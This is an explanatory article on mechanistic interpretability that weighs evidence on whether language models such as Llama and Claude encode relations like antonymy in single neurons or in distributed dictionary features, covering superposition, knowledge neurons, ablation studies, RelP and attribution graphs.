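# Whether language models encode relations such as antonymy in single neurons or in distributed features

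## What antonymy is, and where a transformer could hold it

Antonymy is the relation between words of opposite meaning, such as "hot" and "cold". A large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, easily completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, disagree about how the network holds or computes the link between the two words. Some find a few neurons, the network's smallest units, that serve one relation. Others find a pattern spread across many neurons, or a signal from a handful of attention heads, the components that move information from word to word. Still others doubt that any general unit for antonymy exists and suspect that the network uses a separate mechanism for each pair of words.

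A relation is a link that holds between many pairs of words or things. "Is the capital of" holds between Paris and France, Cairo and Egypt, and nearly two hundred other pairs. The dispute about antonymy extends to factual relations like this one. A network could store the pairs as a list, and it is an open question whether it also has something that all the pairs share.

### Kinds of opposite

Linguists classify opposites by their entailments, and Cann (2011), in *Sense Relations*, gives the standard tests. Gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", are on a scale with a middle. Hot soup is not cold, but soup that is not hot may be lukewarm. Complementaries, such as "dead" and "alive", have no middle, so denying one implies the other, at least for things that can be alive (a rock is neither). Converses, such as "parent" and "child", describe the same relationship from opposite sides. If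 Mary is Hilary's child, then Hilary is Mary's parent.

Some linguists use "antonym" only for gradable adjectives. WordNet, a hand-built database of English word relations from which many experiments draw their pairs, also applies it to nouns, verbs and adverbs, so in research on language models "antonymy" usually covers opposites of every kind. People do not fully agree on where the class ends. For *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013), Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues had about eight paid annotators judge each of some 1,500 WordNet pairs. On average, 92% of a pair's annotators agreed on whether the two words contrast in meaning, and 78% agreed on whether they are true opposites, so firmly paired that one brings the other to mind. Many pairs also fell under more than one kind of opposite.

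A word's opposite also depends on context. The usual opposite of "dry" is "wet", but for wine it is "sweet" and for skin it is "soft". "Red" has no obvious opposite on its own, but for wine it is "white" and for traffic lights it is "green". Cann treats such cases as a difficulty for any definition of antonymy over words rather than concepts. Because of these cases, a fixed table from each word to its opposite would not be enough for a language model. The mechanism that finds the opposite has to use the surrounding text.

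### Why opposites are hard for a system that learns from context

A language model learns what words mean from the words around them. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar sentences get similar vectors. This is a problem for opposites, because almost any sentence about hot soup could be about cold soup. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) calls this the distributional paradox of antonyms. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "small" include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big".

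Mohammad and colleagues took 1,358 strongly contrasting word pairs, matched each with a synonym pair and a random pair that shared one of its words, and scored how similar the contexts of the two words in each pair were. The average score was 0.064 for contrasting pairs, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs, so opposites share contexts slightly more than synonyms do. But the spread within each group was far larger than the gap between groups, so a pair's score cannot show whether its words are opposites or synonyms.

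Opposites also occur together, in phrases of the form "from X to Y" or "either X or Y". The usual measure of such association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. In the British National Corpus, counting words within five words of each other, Mohammad and colleagues found an average PMI of 1.471 for contrasting pairs, 0.412 for synonyms and 0.032 for random pairs. Association alone is a poor guide to opposites, although it might explain why a model answers "cold" to "hot" without encoding any relation between them. On average, 3,559 other words had a higher PMI with the given word than its opposite had. PMI overstates the association of rare words, which inflates that count, but a model that simply produced the most strongly associated word would still miss most opposites.

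*Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) showed that word vectors contain the information that separates antonyms from synonyms. This information doesn't seem to have a simple geometric form, however. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared vectors from several older and newer models and found that antonym pairs and synonym pairs lie at similar angles to each other. Luisto then tried to classify pairs as antonyms or synonyms, with no word shared between training and test. Logistic regression, which can draw only a flat boundary, reached an accuracy between 0.47 and 0.52 on the raw vectors, which is about chance. A shallow neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached between 0.64 and 0.85.

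Part of the reason is algebraic. The relation between countries and capitals can be pictured as a fixed shift, where adding one vector to "France" lands near "Paris" and adding the same vector to "Italy" lands near "Rome". Antonymy is symmetric, so the same vector v would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot". That requires 2v = 0, so v must be zero. The linguist Lynne Murphy's definition, which Luisto takes up, presents a second obstacle. It says that antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties but one. That property is temperature for "hot" and "cold" but length for "long" and "short", so the pairs have no common direction to shift along. The algebra rules out a constant shift between word vectors, but a deep network could still use some other transformation, a separate signal that an opposite is wanted, or both.

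### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, and a stack of blocks updates it; Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 blocks. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after block i is

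r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the block's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Because components only add, information stays in the stream until a later component subtracts it. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

An attention head moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works. The head multiplies the stream at each token by a matrix W_V, then averages the results, weighted by how much the current position draws on each earlier one. It multiplies the average by another matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The choice of which positions to draw on is therefore separate from how the head transforms the information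 it takes from them. The combined matrix W_O W_V could in principle turn a vector for "hot" into a vector for "cold".

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers typically about four times as long, applies a non-linear function to those numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices, after the non-linear function, are the neurons' activations, one per neuron at each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each block, about 459,000 in all.

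Given the prompt "The opposite of hot is", the model predicts the next word at the position of "is", so attention heads have to bring in information about "opposite" and "hot" from earlier positions. The step from "hot" to "cold" could happen in several places. A head could carry "opposite" to the position of "hot", where an MLP layer could produce "cold", and a later head could carry that to "is". Heads could instead carry both words to "is", where an MLP layer could combine them. Or a head could convert "hot" to "cold" itself while moving the information to "is".

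### Why neurons are special and stream coordinates are not

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but Elhage and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to treat each number as a unit that might stand for something. Components read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and they write to it the same way. If someone rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would compute the same function with different numbers in every coordinate. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, which means that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

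This trick does not work for neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the result depends on which axes the network uses, the neurons' axes are called a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for coordinates of this kind. They add that a privileged basis only makes it possible for meaningful features to line up with single neurons, and that often they do not.

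An MLP layer's second matrix maps its neuron activations back into the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, they needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than MLP output coordinates. We would therefore learn almost nothing about how local antonymy is from finding it spread over hundreds of stream coordinates.

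Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a small model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates took extreme values, which an arbitrary basis should not produce. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates weight by weight. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. So the alignment with particular coordinates looks like a by-product of training, and the model does not depend on it.

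### Tools for finding and testing features

If a feature, a unit of meaning that the model represents, need not be a neuron, researchers need some other way to find it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. From an activation vector x it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc and the b terms are learned and g is a non-linear function, traditionally ReLU. Training pushes most entries of f to zero. The SAE then rebuilds x as a sum of dictionary directions, weighted by the entries of f. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that make it large. The rebuilding always leaves some error, and a different dictionary can divide the same activations differently.

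A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore approximate the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the state of the network at one point.

A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that learns to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether two words are antonyms. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, since, as Diera and Scherp note, probes capture correlations. To test whether the model uses a component, researchers can ablate it by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts, then check what the model gets wrong. The average is usually safer, because the component may never output zero in normal use.

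### Three meanings of "encoding antonymy"

The claim that a model encodes antonymy can mean three things. The model may detect that two words already in the text, such as "hot" and "cold", are opposites. It may represent that the task is to give opposites, as it should after a list such as "big, small; fast, slow", even before the next word to be reversed appears. Or it may compute the opposite of a word, producing "cold" when the text contains only "hot".

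A network could use separate machinery to recognize antonyms, register that an opposite is wanted, and compute that opposite. Recognition takes two words and needs only a yes or a no. Registering the task could take a single switch, identical for every pair, but computing the opposite has to give a different output for each word. Suppose a model has one general switch for "opposite wanted" and thousands of separate entries behind it, one from "hot" to "cold", another from "long" to "short". A researcher who studied the switch would correctly report a general antonym feature, while one who studied the entries would correctly report no such feature among them.

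What an experiment can show about antonymy therefore depends on the model's input. Diera and Scherp gave their models sentences such as "The word A relates to B", with an antonym pair in place of A and B, and trained probes on the activations. Because the sentences contain both words and don't call for an opposite, the results are evidence about how models recognize antonyms. If copying a vector from one prompt into another makes a model start giving opposites, that is evidence about how it registers the task. To learn how a model computes an opposite, researchers have to intervene in the network while it is producing one that the prompt does not contain.

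### Local codes, distributed codes and superposition

In a local code, each unit represents one thing, so a neuron for antonymy would be active for antonymy and nothing else. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky gave the distinction its modern form in 1986, in their work on what were then called connectionist networks. Arora and colleagues credit Smolensky with the point that a network's concepts need not correspond to its individual neurons.

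Four neurons are enough to show how a distributed code works. Let them carry four relations, each along its own direction:

| Relation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Antonymy | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| "Is a kind of" | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| "Is the capital of" | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Neuron 1 is positive for all four relations, so its sign doesn't distinguish them. Neuron 2 is positive for synonymy and antonymy and negative for the other two. Neurons 3 and 4 also split the relations two against two, but group them differently. Anyone who studied these neurons one at a time would conclude that none is specific to antonymy, and might conclude that the network does not represent it.

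A dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) recovers it. If antonymy is present with strength 3, the activations are (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5). Their dot product with the antonymy direction is 3, and with each of the other directions it is 0. The method also works for mixtures. Antonymy at strength 2 together with "is the capital of" at strength 1 gives (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5), and the four dot products, in the order of the table, are 0, 2, 0 and 1.

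In the same example, ablating neuron 1 (setting it to zero) in the pure antonymy case lowers the antonymy reading from 3 to 2.25. It also moves the other three readings from 0 to −0.75, even though those relations were not present. If a model encodes antonymy in a distributed code, then, removing one neuron should have a modest effect on antonymy and side effects on other relations.

This distributed code has four relations and four neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If we add a fifth relation to the same four neurons, with a direction of length 1, the squares of its dot products with the four existing directions must add up to 1. At least one dot product is therefore ½ or more in size, and the fifth relation will affect the reading for that existing relation whenever it is active. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference. It can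 be small in a space of thousands of dimensions, because a great many directions can be almost at right angles to each other. It also does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any one time.

They trained small toy networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU at the output and sparse features, the network stored more than 5, but the features interfered with one another. Antonymy can therefore have a distributed code without superposition, as in the table. If there is superposition among neurons, at least some features must lack a neuron of their own, though an important feature might still have one.

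A transformer could encode antonymy in a single neuron, a few dozen neurons, thousands of neurons, or one direction over all the neurons of a layer. If one of Llama's 459,000 neurons encodes the relation, setting that neuron to zero should remove it. If a few dozen neurons encode it, each would have a share large enough to measure. But if a direction spread its weight evenly over a layer's 14,336 neurons, removing any one of them would lower the reading by one part in 14,336, which is too little to detect in experiments on single neurons. Subtracting the direction itself would remove the relation in one step.

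Antonymy could involve thousands of neurons without being encoded as a single direction over them, though the two findings are easy to confuse. Each neuron might help with a few word pairs and have nothing else in common with the others, in which case no fixed set of weights could read antonymy from all of them. If antonymy is a single direction, the neurons' activations change in the same pattern for "hot", "long" and "alive".

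## The case for neurons that serve one relation

The simplest way for a network to encode a relation would be to devote some of its neurons to it. A neuron for "is the capital of" would activate whenever a prompt asked for a country's capital, and a model without that neuron would stop giving capitals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for such neurons in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They hypothesize that these neurons detect a relation in the input and guide the model towards an answer. Arora and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with its own neurons as with the features of a sparse dictionary. If so, researchers should look at neurons first, since a dictionary takes extra training and is only approximate.

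### A short history

A well-known early example is the "sentiment neuron" in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), although sentiment is a property of a text, not a relation between two things. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. This older design reads text one step at a time and carries its memory forward as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this network. A threshold on just one of these numbers classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers fixed that number at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, it produced favourable or unfavourable reviews to match, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a kind sentence. Sentiment is also unusually useful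 for predicting product reviews, which were all that this network had read.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the idea to transformers and to facts. They worked with BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each MLP neuron a score for each prompt:

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα,

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is turned down to a fraction α of it. As written, the integral equals the probability that the model loses when this one neuron goes to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps, then kept the neurons that scored high on most of the differently worded prompts for a fact.

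Dai and colleagues linked each fact to about four neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by removing the output of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across a relation's facts. For "place of birth", this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answer, by 107%, but by only 1% on other relations.

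These numbers are less impressive than they look. The method adjusted its threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so "about four" is partly a choice. Before any erasure, BERT's perplexity on places of birth was 1,450, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words, so there was little knowledge to erase. For citizenship, which BERT predicted much better, erasure raised perplexity by 37%, compared with 4% on other relations.

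Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural, so the procedure is not specific to stored facts. They also found that editing the neurons shifted the model's probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer was most probable, and that the patterns they located followed surface cues such as which words often occur together. They call the idea that these neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification".

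### Relation-specific neurons in Llama 2

Dai and colleagues started from single facts and looked for neurons they shared. Liu and colleagues searched directly for neurons that serve a relation, using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They tested 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, including a company's chief executive, a landmark's country, a person's mother and a star's constellation. A typical prompt was "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

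For each relation, Liu and colleagues set aside 50 facts and used the rest to select neurons, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They mixed these with four times as many prompts for other relations, averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each prompt, and ranked the prompts by that average. A neuron's average precision is 1 if all the prompts for the relation rank at the top, and about 0.2 if the order is random, because a fifth of the prompts belong to the relation. In the smaller model, they took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons out of 835,584 (0.36%) and set their outputs to zero while the model answered questions about the 50 held-out facts. The subjects of these questions had not appeared in the selection prompts for that relation. As a control, they did the same with 3,000 random neurons and averaged the results over ten draws.

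Removing the selected neurons noticeably lowered accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations in both models, while removing random neurons made little difference. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that relation-specific neurons exist and that they respond to the relation regardless of the people or things it connects.

Liu and colleagues count the outputs of all three matrices in each Llama MLP layer as neurons, which is unusual. Two of the matrices, "gate" and "up", each supply one number to every neuron. The neuron's activation is the up number multiplied by a non-linear function of the gate number. The third matrix, "down", writes the activations back to the residual stream. An ordinary neuron therefore appears twice in their list, once for each input matrix, and setting either entry to zero switches it off, so 3,000 entries could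 correspond to as few as 1,500 neurons. The list also includes the 4,096 outputs of each down matrix. These are coordinates of the MLP output, whose axes are arbitrary, so they are poor candidates for a local code.

### Cumulativity, versatility and interference

Liu and colleagues repeated the ablation in the smaller model with sets of 10 to 50,000 neurons, and the effect varied widely by relation. Removing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on which instrument a musician plays fell about as steeply. But the model still got about 20% of occupations right after losing 50,000 neurons, or 6% of the total. Most relations lost much of their accuracy only after 3,000 or 10,000 neurons were removed.

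The more of a relation's neurons they remove, the more of its facts fail, an effect they call *cumulativity*. One possible explanation is that each neuron serves its own few facts, so removing more neurons affects more facts. To test this, they took 103 questions that the model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but wrongly without the top 3,000, and removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. The model got 25 of the 103 wrong. It could answer the other 78 with either group removed, but not both, so the neurons can compensate for one another's removal.

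Facts that the models still recalled after 3,000 neurons were removed also tended to be more common in Dolma, a public collection of text that Liu and colleagues used because Llama 2's training data is not available. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

Liu and colleagues use the term *versatility* for neurons that serve several relations. The sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though many of the same people appeared in both sets of prompts, which may account for part of the overlap. "Occupation" and "position in a sport" shared 297, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 11. Removing one relation's neurons sometimes also affected a less similar relation. In both models, removing the constellation neurons lowered accuracy in identifying the continent a landmark is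 on, and Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location.

Liu and colleagues also translated the held-out questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Removing the neurons they had selected with English prompts lowered accuracy in nearly every language, although the model had answered many of the Chinese and Japanese questions poorly even before the removal.

Liu and colleagues use *interference* to mean that removing the neurons for one relation can improve a model's accuracy on another. In the smaller model, removing the neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations raised accuracy on people's mothers. Whether removal helps or hurts can also depend on model size. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country helped the smaller model name the continent but hurt the larger one. The researchers found no consistent pattern of these effects across the two models,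 even though both were trained on the same data. A map of relation neurons in one model may therefore be of little use for understanding another.

### Are neurons as good as dictionary features?

The usual objection to studying neurons is that a dictionary of learned features gives smaller and cleaner explanations. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, small sets of components that suffice for a behaviour. They studied subject–verb agreement, in which the model must follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put a misleading noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team selected circuits on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 more.

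They measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb form by m, the difference between the scores of the two forms. To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the units averaged out. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest, which should bring the same ratio down to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

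Circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to perfect scores on both tests. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller at the same quality. Results were similar for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

These figures depend on how the researchers choose the neurons. With integrated gradients, a method of the same family as Dai and colleagues' score, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, short for relevance patching, which works as follows:

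1. Run the model on a prompt and record what every component does.
2. Treat some of the recorded quantities as constants. These are the weights that each attention head puts on earlier tokens, the divisor that rescales the stream before each layer, and part of the gate function. That function is x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(x) fixed. The model's output on this prompt stays the same, but almost every step is now a multiplication by a constant.
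3. One non-linear step remains, the product of the gate and up numbers inside each neuron, since both depend on the input. Halve the gradient wherever it passes through this product.
4. Work backwards from m to get its gradient with respect to every neuron's activation. One pass is enough, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.
5. Multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation. For paired sentences, use the difference between its activations on the two sentences instead. A neuron with activation 2 on "The parents", −1 on "The parent" and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1.5.

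Halving the slope in step 3 prevents double counting. With the constants fixed, a neuron computes something like 3x · 2x = 6x². At x = 1 its value is 6 and its slope is 12, so multiplying input by slope would credit the input with 12, twice what the neuron produces. With the slope halved, the credit matches the neuron's output, and the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. RelP uses the simplified model only for scoring. Arora and colleagues then test the top-scoring neurons in the original model, so a bad approximation would show up as low faithfulness.

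For this task, researchers can find a small circuit without a dictionary. But 200 neurons can form a small circuit without each having a clear function. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They also ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working. The result therefore covers the MLP layers' share of the task but doesn't show how much the heads contribute.

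### A neuron for state capitals

The best single-neuron evidence comes from a case study in the same paper. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions of the texts that activate each neuron, and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

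The researchers then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Steering the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in block 23, was active on every prompt in the set. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by changing only this neuron's activation.

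Neuron 8,079 is much closer to a neuron for a relation than anything in Llama 2, where the smallest set that Liu and colleagues removed had 10 neurons. Being active on every prompt is not enough evidence, because Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 other neurons that appeared in every dataset they tried, at many token positions, and seemed to carry nothing specific to any task. Neuron 8,079 differs from those 12 in its description, which comes from other texts, and in the steering result. All 50 questions ask for a state capital, though, so we can't tell from them whether the neuron also matters for national capitals or for unrelated questions.

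A single neuron is also limited because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Neuron 8,079 can push the model towards capitals in general, but it cannot by itself push towards Austin when the state is Texas and towards Sacramento when the state is California. It is best understood as part of the mechanism that registers which kind of answer the question calls for. Other components, plausibly the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups, have to supply the particular city. Similarly, a single neuron for antonymy could push the model towards antonyms in general, but it could not by itself select the antonym of a particular word.

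### Three thousand neurons are not one

The neurons that Liu and colleagues found are local only in a loose sense. Their results rule out a code that spreads a relation evenly over the whole network, since removing 0.36% of such a code would do almost nothing. But the effects they observed would also occur if the code were distributed unevenly, with a relation as a direction over all the MLP neurons and most of its weight on a few thousand of them. Each of those neurons would be a fair detector of the relation, so average precision would find them. Removing more of them would do more damage, and the removals would also affect other relations.

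The set also has no natural boundary. They chose 3,000 neurons because that number gave good coverage without being too large, and because performance on other relations remained mostly stable up to about that point. This stability still supports their view, and more strongly than the comparison with random neurons, because it shows that the damage is fairly specific. Even with 50,000 neurons removed, performance on the other relations seldom fell to near zero. The exception was the set for company headquarters, whose removal lowered performance on every relation, perhaps because it contained neurons the model needs to produce any text at all.

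Liu and colleagues ranked neurons one at a time, but their ablations show only the combined effect of large groups. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work as showing that relation information "can be isolated at the level of individual neurons", which is true of the ranking but not shown by the ablations.

### Relations, wordings and answers

The prompts for a relation also share wording. Questions about chief executives all follow the same templates, which contain words that questions about constellations do not. A neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would therefore get a high average precision. Removing it could well make the model fail on the held-out questions too, even though their subjects are different, because they use the same templates.

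The translated questions partly answer this objection, because a neuron tied to English spelling should not matter when the question is in German or Japanese. But a neuron for the meaning of a word such as "constellation", in any language, would also pass this test, even if it had nothing to do with the link between a star and its constellation. A stronger test would give only examples, such as "France, Paris; Italy, Rome; Egypt,", without naming the relation.

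A neuron that promotes a particular answer, such as "Europe", could also be mistaken for one that serves a relation. The held-out questions have new subjects, but for some relations they must reuse answers because there are so few. A landmark, for example, can be on only one of seven continents. Liu and colleagues suspect that 50 neurons were enough to damage the constellation facts because a relation with few distinct answers may depend on fewer neurons. If they are right, some of those neurons may promote particular answers more than they serve the relation.

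They checked whether the type of subject, rather than the relation, could explain the result by using the same method to find neurons for subject types such as companies and landmarks. In the larger model, the neurons for "chief executive of" overlapped clearly with those for "company", and the neurons for a landmark's continent overlapped clearly with those for "landmark". Most neurons were in either a relation set or a subject-type set but not both, so the type of subject explains some of the result but not most of it.

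### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron that is very important for one concept may also respond to others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in several models, including GPT-2. For each class of text, such as positive or negative film reviews, they selected the 30% of units with the highest activations. The sets for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

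Units for different topics overlap, so disabling those for one topic also lowers accuracy on others. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, Haider and colleagues set to zero the 30% of units most active for one news topic. Accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on that topic and by 66 on the others. They noticed that a unit's activations for each topic tend to cluster around a different average, so they tried zeroing a unit only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the target topic. Accuracy on the target topic fell just as much, but the loss on other topics shrank to 48 points. In their view, a range of a unit's values, rather than the whole unit, represents a concept.

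Their evidence bears on MLP neurons only indirectly, because the units they studied are coordinates of the residual stream, where one would expect mixed responses. Zeroing almost a third of a layer's coordinates is also likely to harm many abilities at once.

However, MLP neurons show the same thing to a lesser degree. The versatility that Liu and colleagues report is one example, even allowing for their unusual way of counting. Arora and colleagues list each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because the two often occur on different texts. One neuron in an agreement circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positively, though less consistently, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

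A neuron that seems to have several functions may have a single one that people have failed to name. In an experiment on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its automatically generated description mentions years such as 2017, in texts about US presidents. The neuron could represent two unrelated concepts, or it could have the single function of ending a number with a 7. The same uncertainty would apply to a neuron that seems to serve both antonymy and something else.

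### From facts to antonymy

None of the 12 relations in Liu and colleagues' experiment is antonymy, which is probably harder to find in this way. Each of the 12 connects one type of thing to another, such as companies to people or stars to constellations. A model can use those types as a clue to the relation, and the overlap with the "company" neurons suggests that it does. With opposites, the types vary from pair to pair. "Hot" and "cold" are temperatures, "buy" and "sell" are actions, and "parent" and "child" are people. Neurons for antonymy would therefore have to respond to something more abstract than the factual relations require.

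State capitals are also a narrow relation, with only 50 pairs, and all the answers are American cities. The case study shows that a single neuron can have a large effect on one relation in one model, which makes a neuron for antonymy possible but not likely. Arora and colleagues looked for one in the same model with the same method and found no neuron that encodes the antonym relation across all their prompts.

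## The case for antonym features spread over many neurons

If antonymy has a distributed code, as in the earlier four-neuron example, a search for an antonym neuron will fail even though the network represents the relation. Researchers who expect this look for antonymy among the features of a learned dictionary instead. Neurons respond to several concepts, and as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, they often have some activation on any text, so it is hard to tell when one is really active. A dictionary feature is zero most of the time, which makes it easier to interpret.

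Two studies found antonym features in this way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) examines Google's Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 blocks. The teams used different dictionaries and prompts, and both found features that become active just before the model produces an opposite.

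### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and every later one. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, who trained some for smaller models, write it as

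z(i) = ReLU(W_enc(i) h(i) + b_enc(i)),

m̂(k) = Σ W_dec(i→k) z(i) + b_dec(k), summed over all layers i up to k,

where h(i) is the input to MLP layer i, z(i) holds the activations of the features that read it, and m̂(k) is the imitated output of layer k.

An attribution graph shows how the features that are active on one prompt lead to the model's answer. Researchers build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and swap each MLP layer for the transcoder's imitation of it.
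2. Add an "error node" wherever the imitation differs from the real output. With the errors included, the total matches the original model exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
3. As in RelP, hold constant each attention head's weights on earlier tokens and the divisors that rescale the stream. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes.
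4. Draw an edge for each contribution. With invented numbers, a "large" feature with an input of 5 might get 4 from "small" features, 2 from features that predict a size and −1 from an error node.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter little to the answer.
6. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, and group features with similar meanings and roles by hand into "supernodes".

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude. They test it by changing the activations of whole supernodes in Claude and checking whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the antonym circuit is one of the successes they chose to publish.

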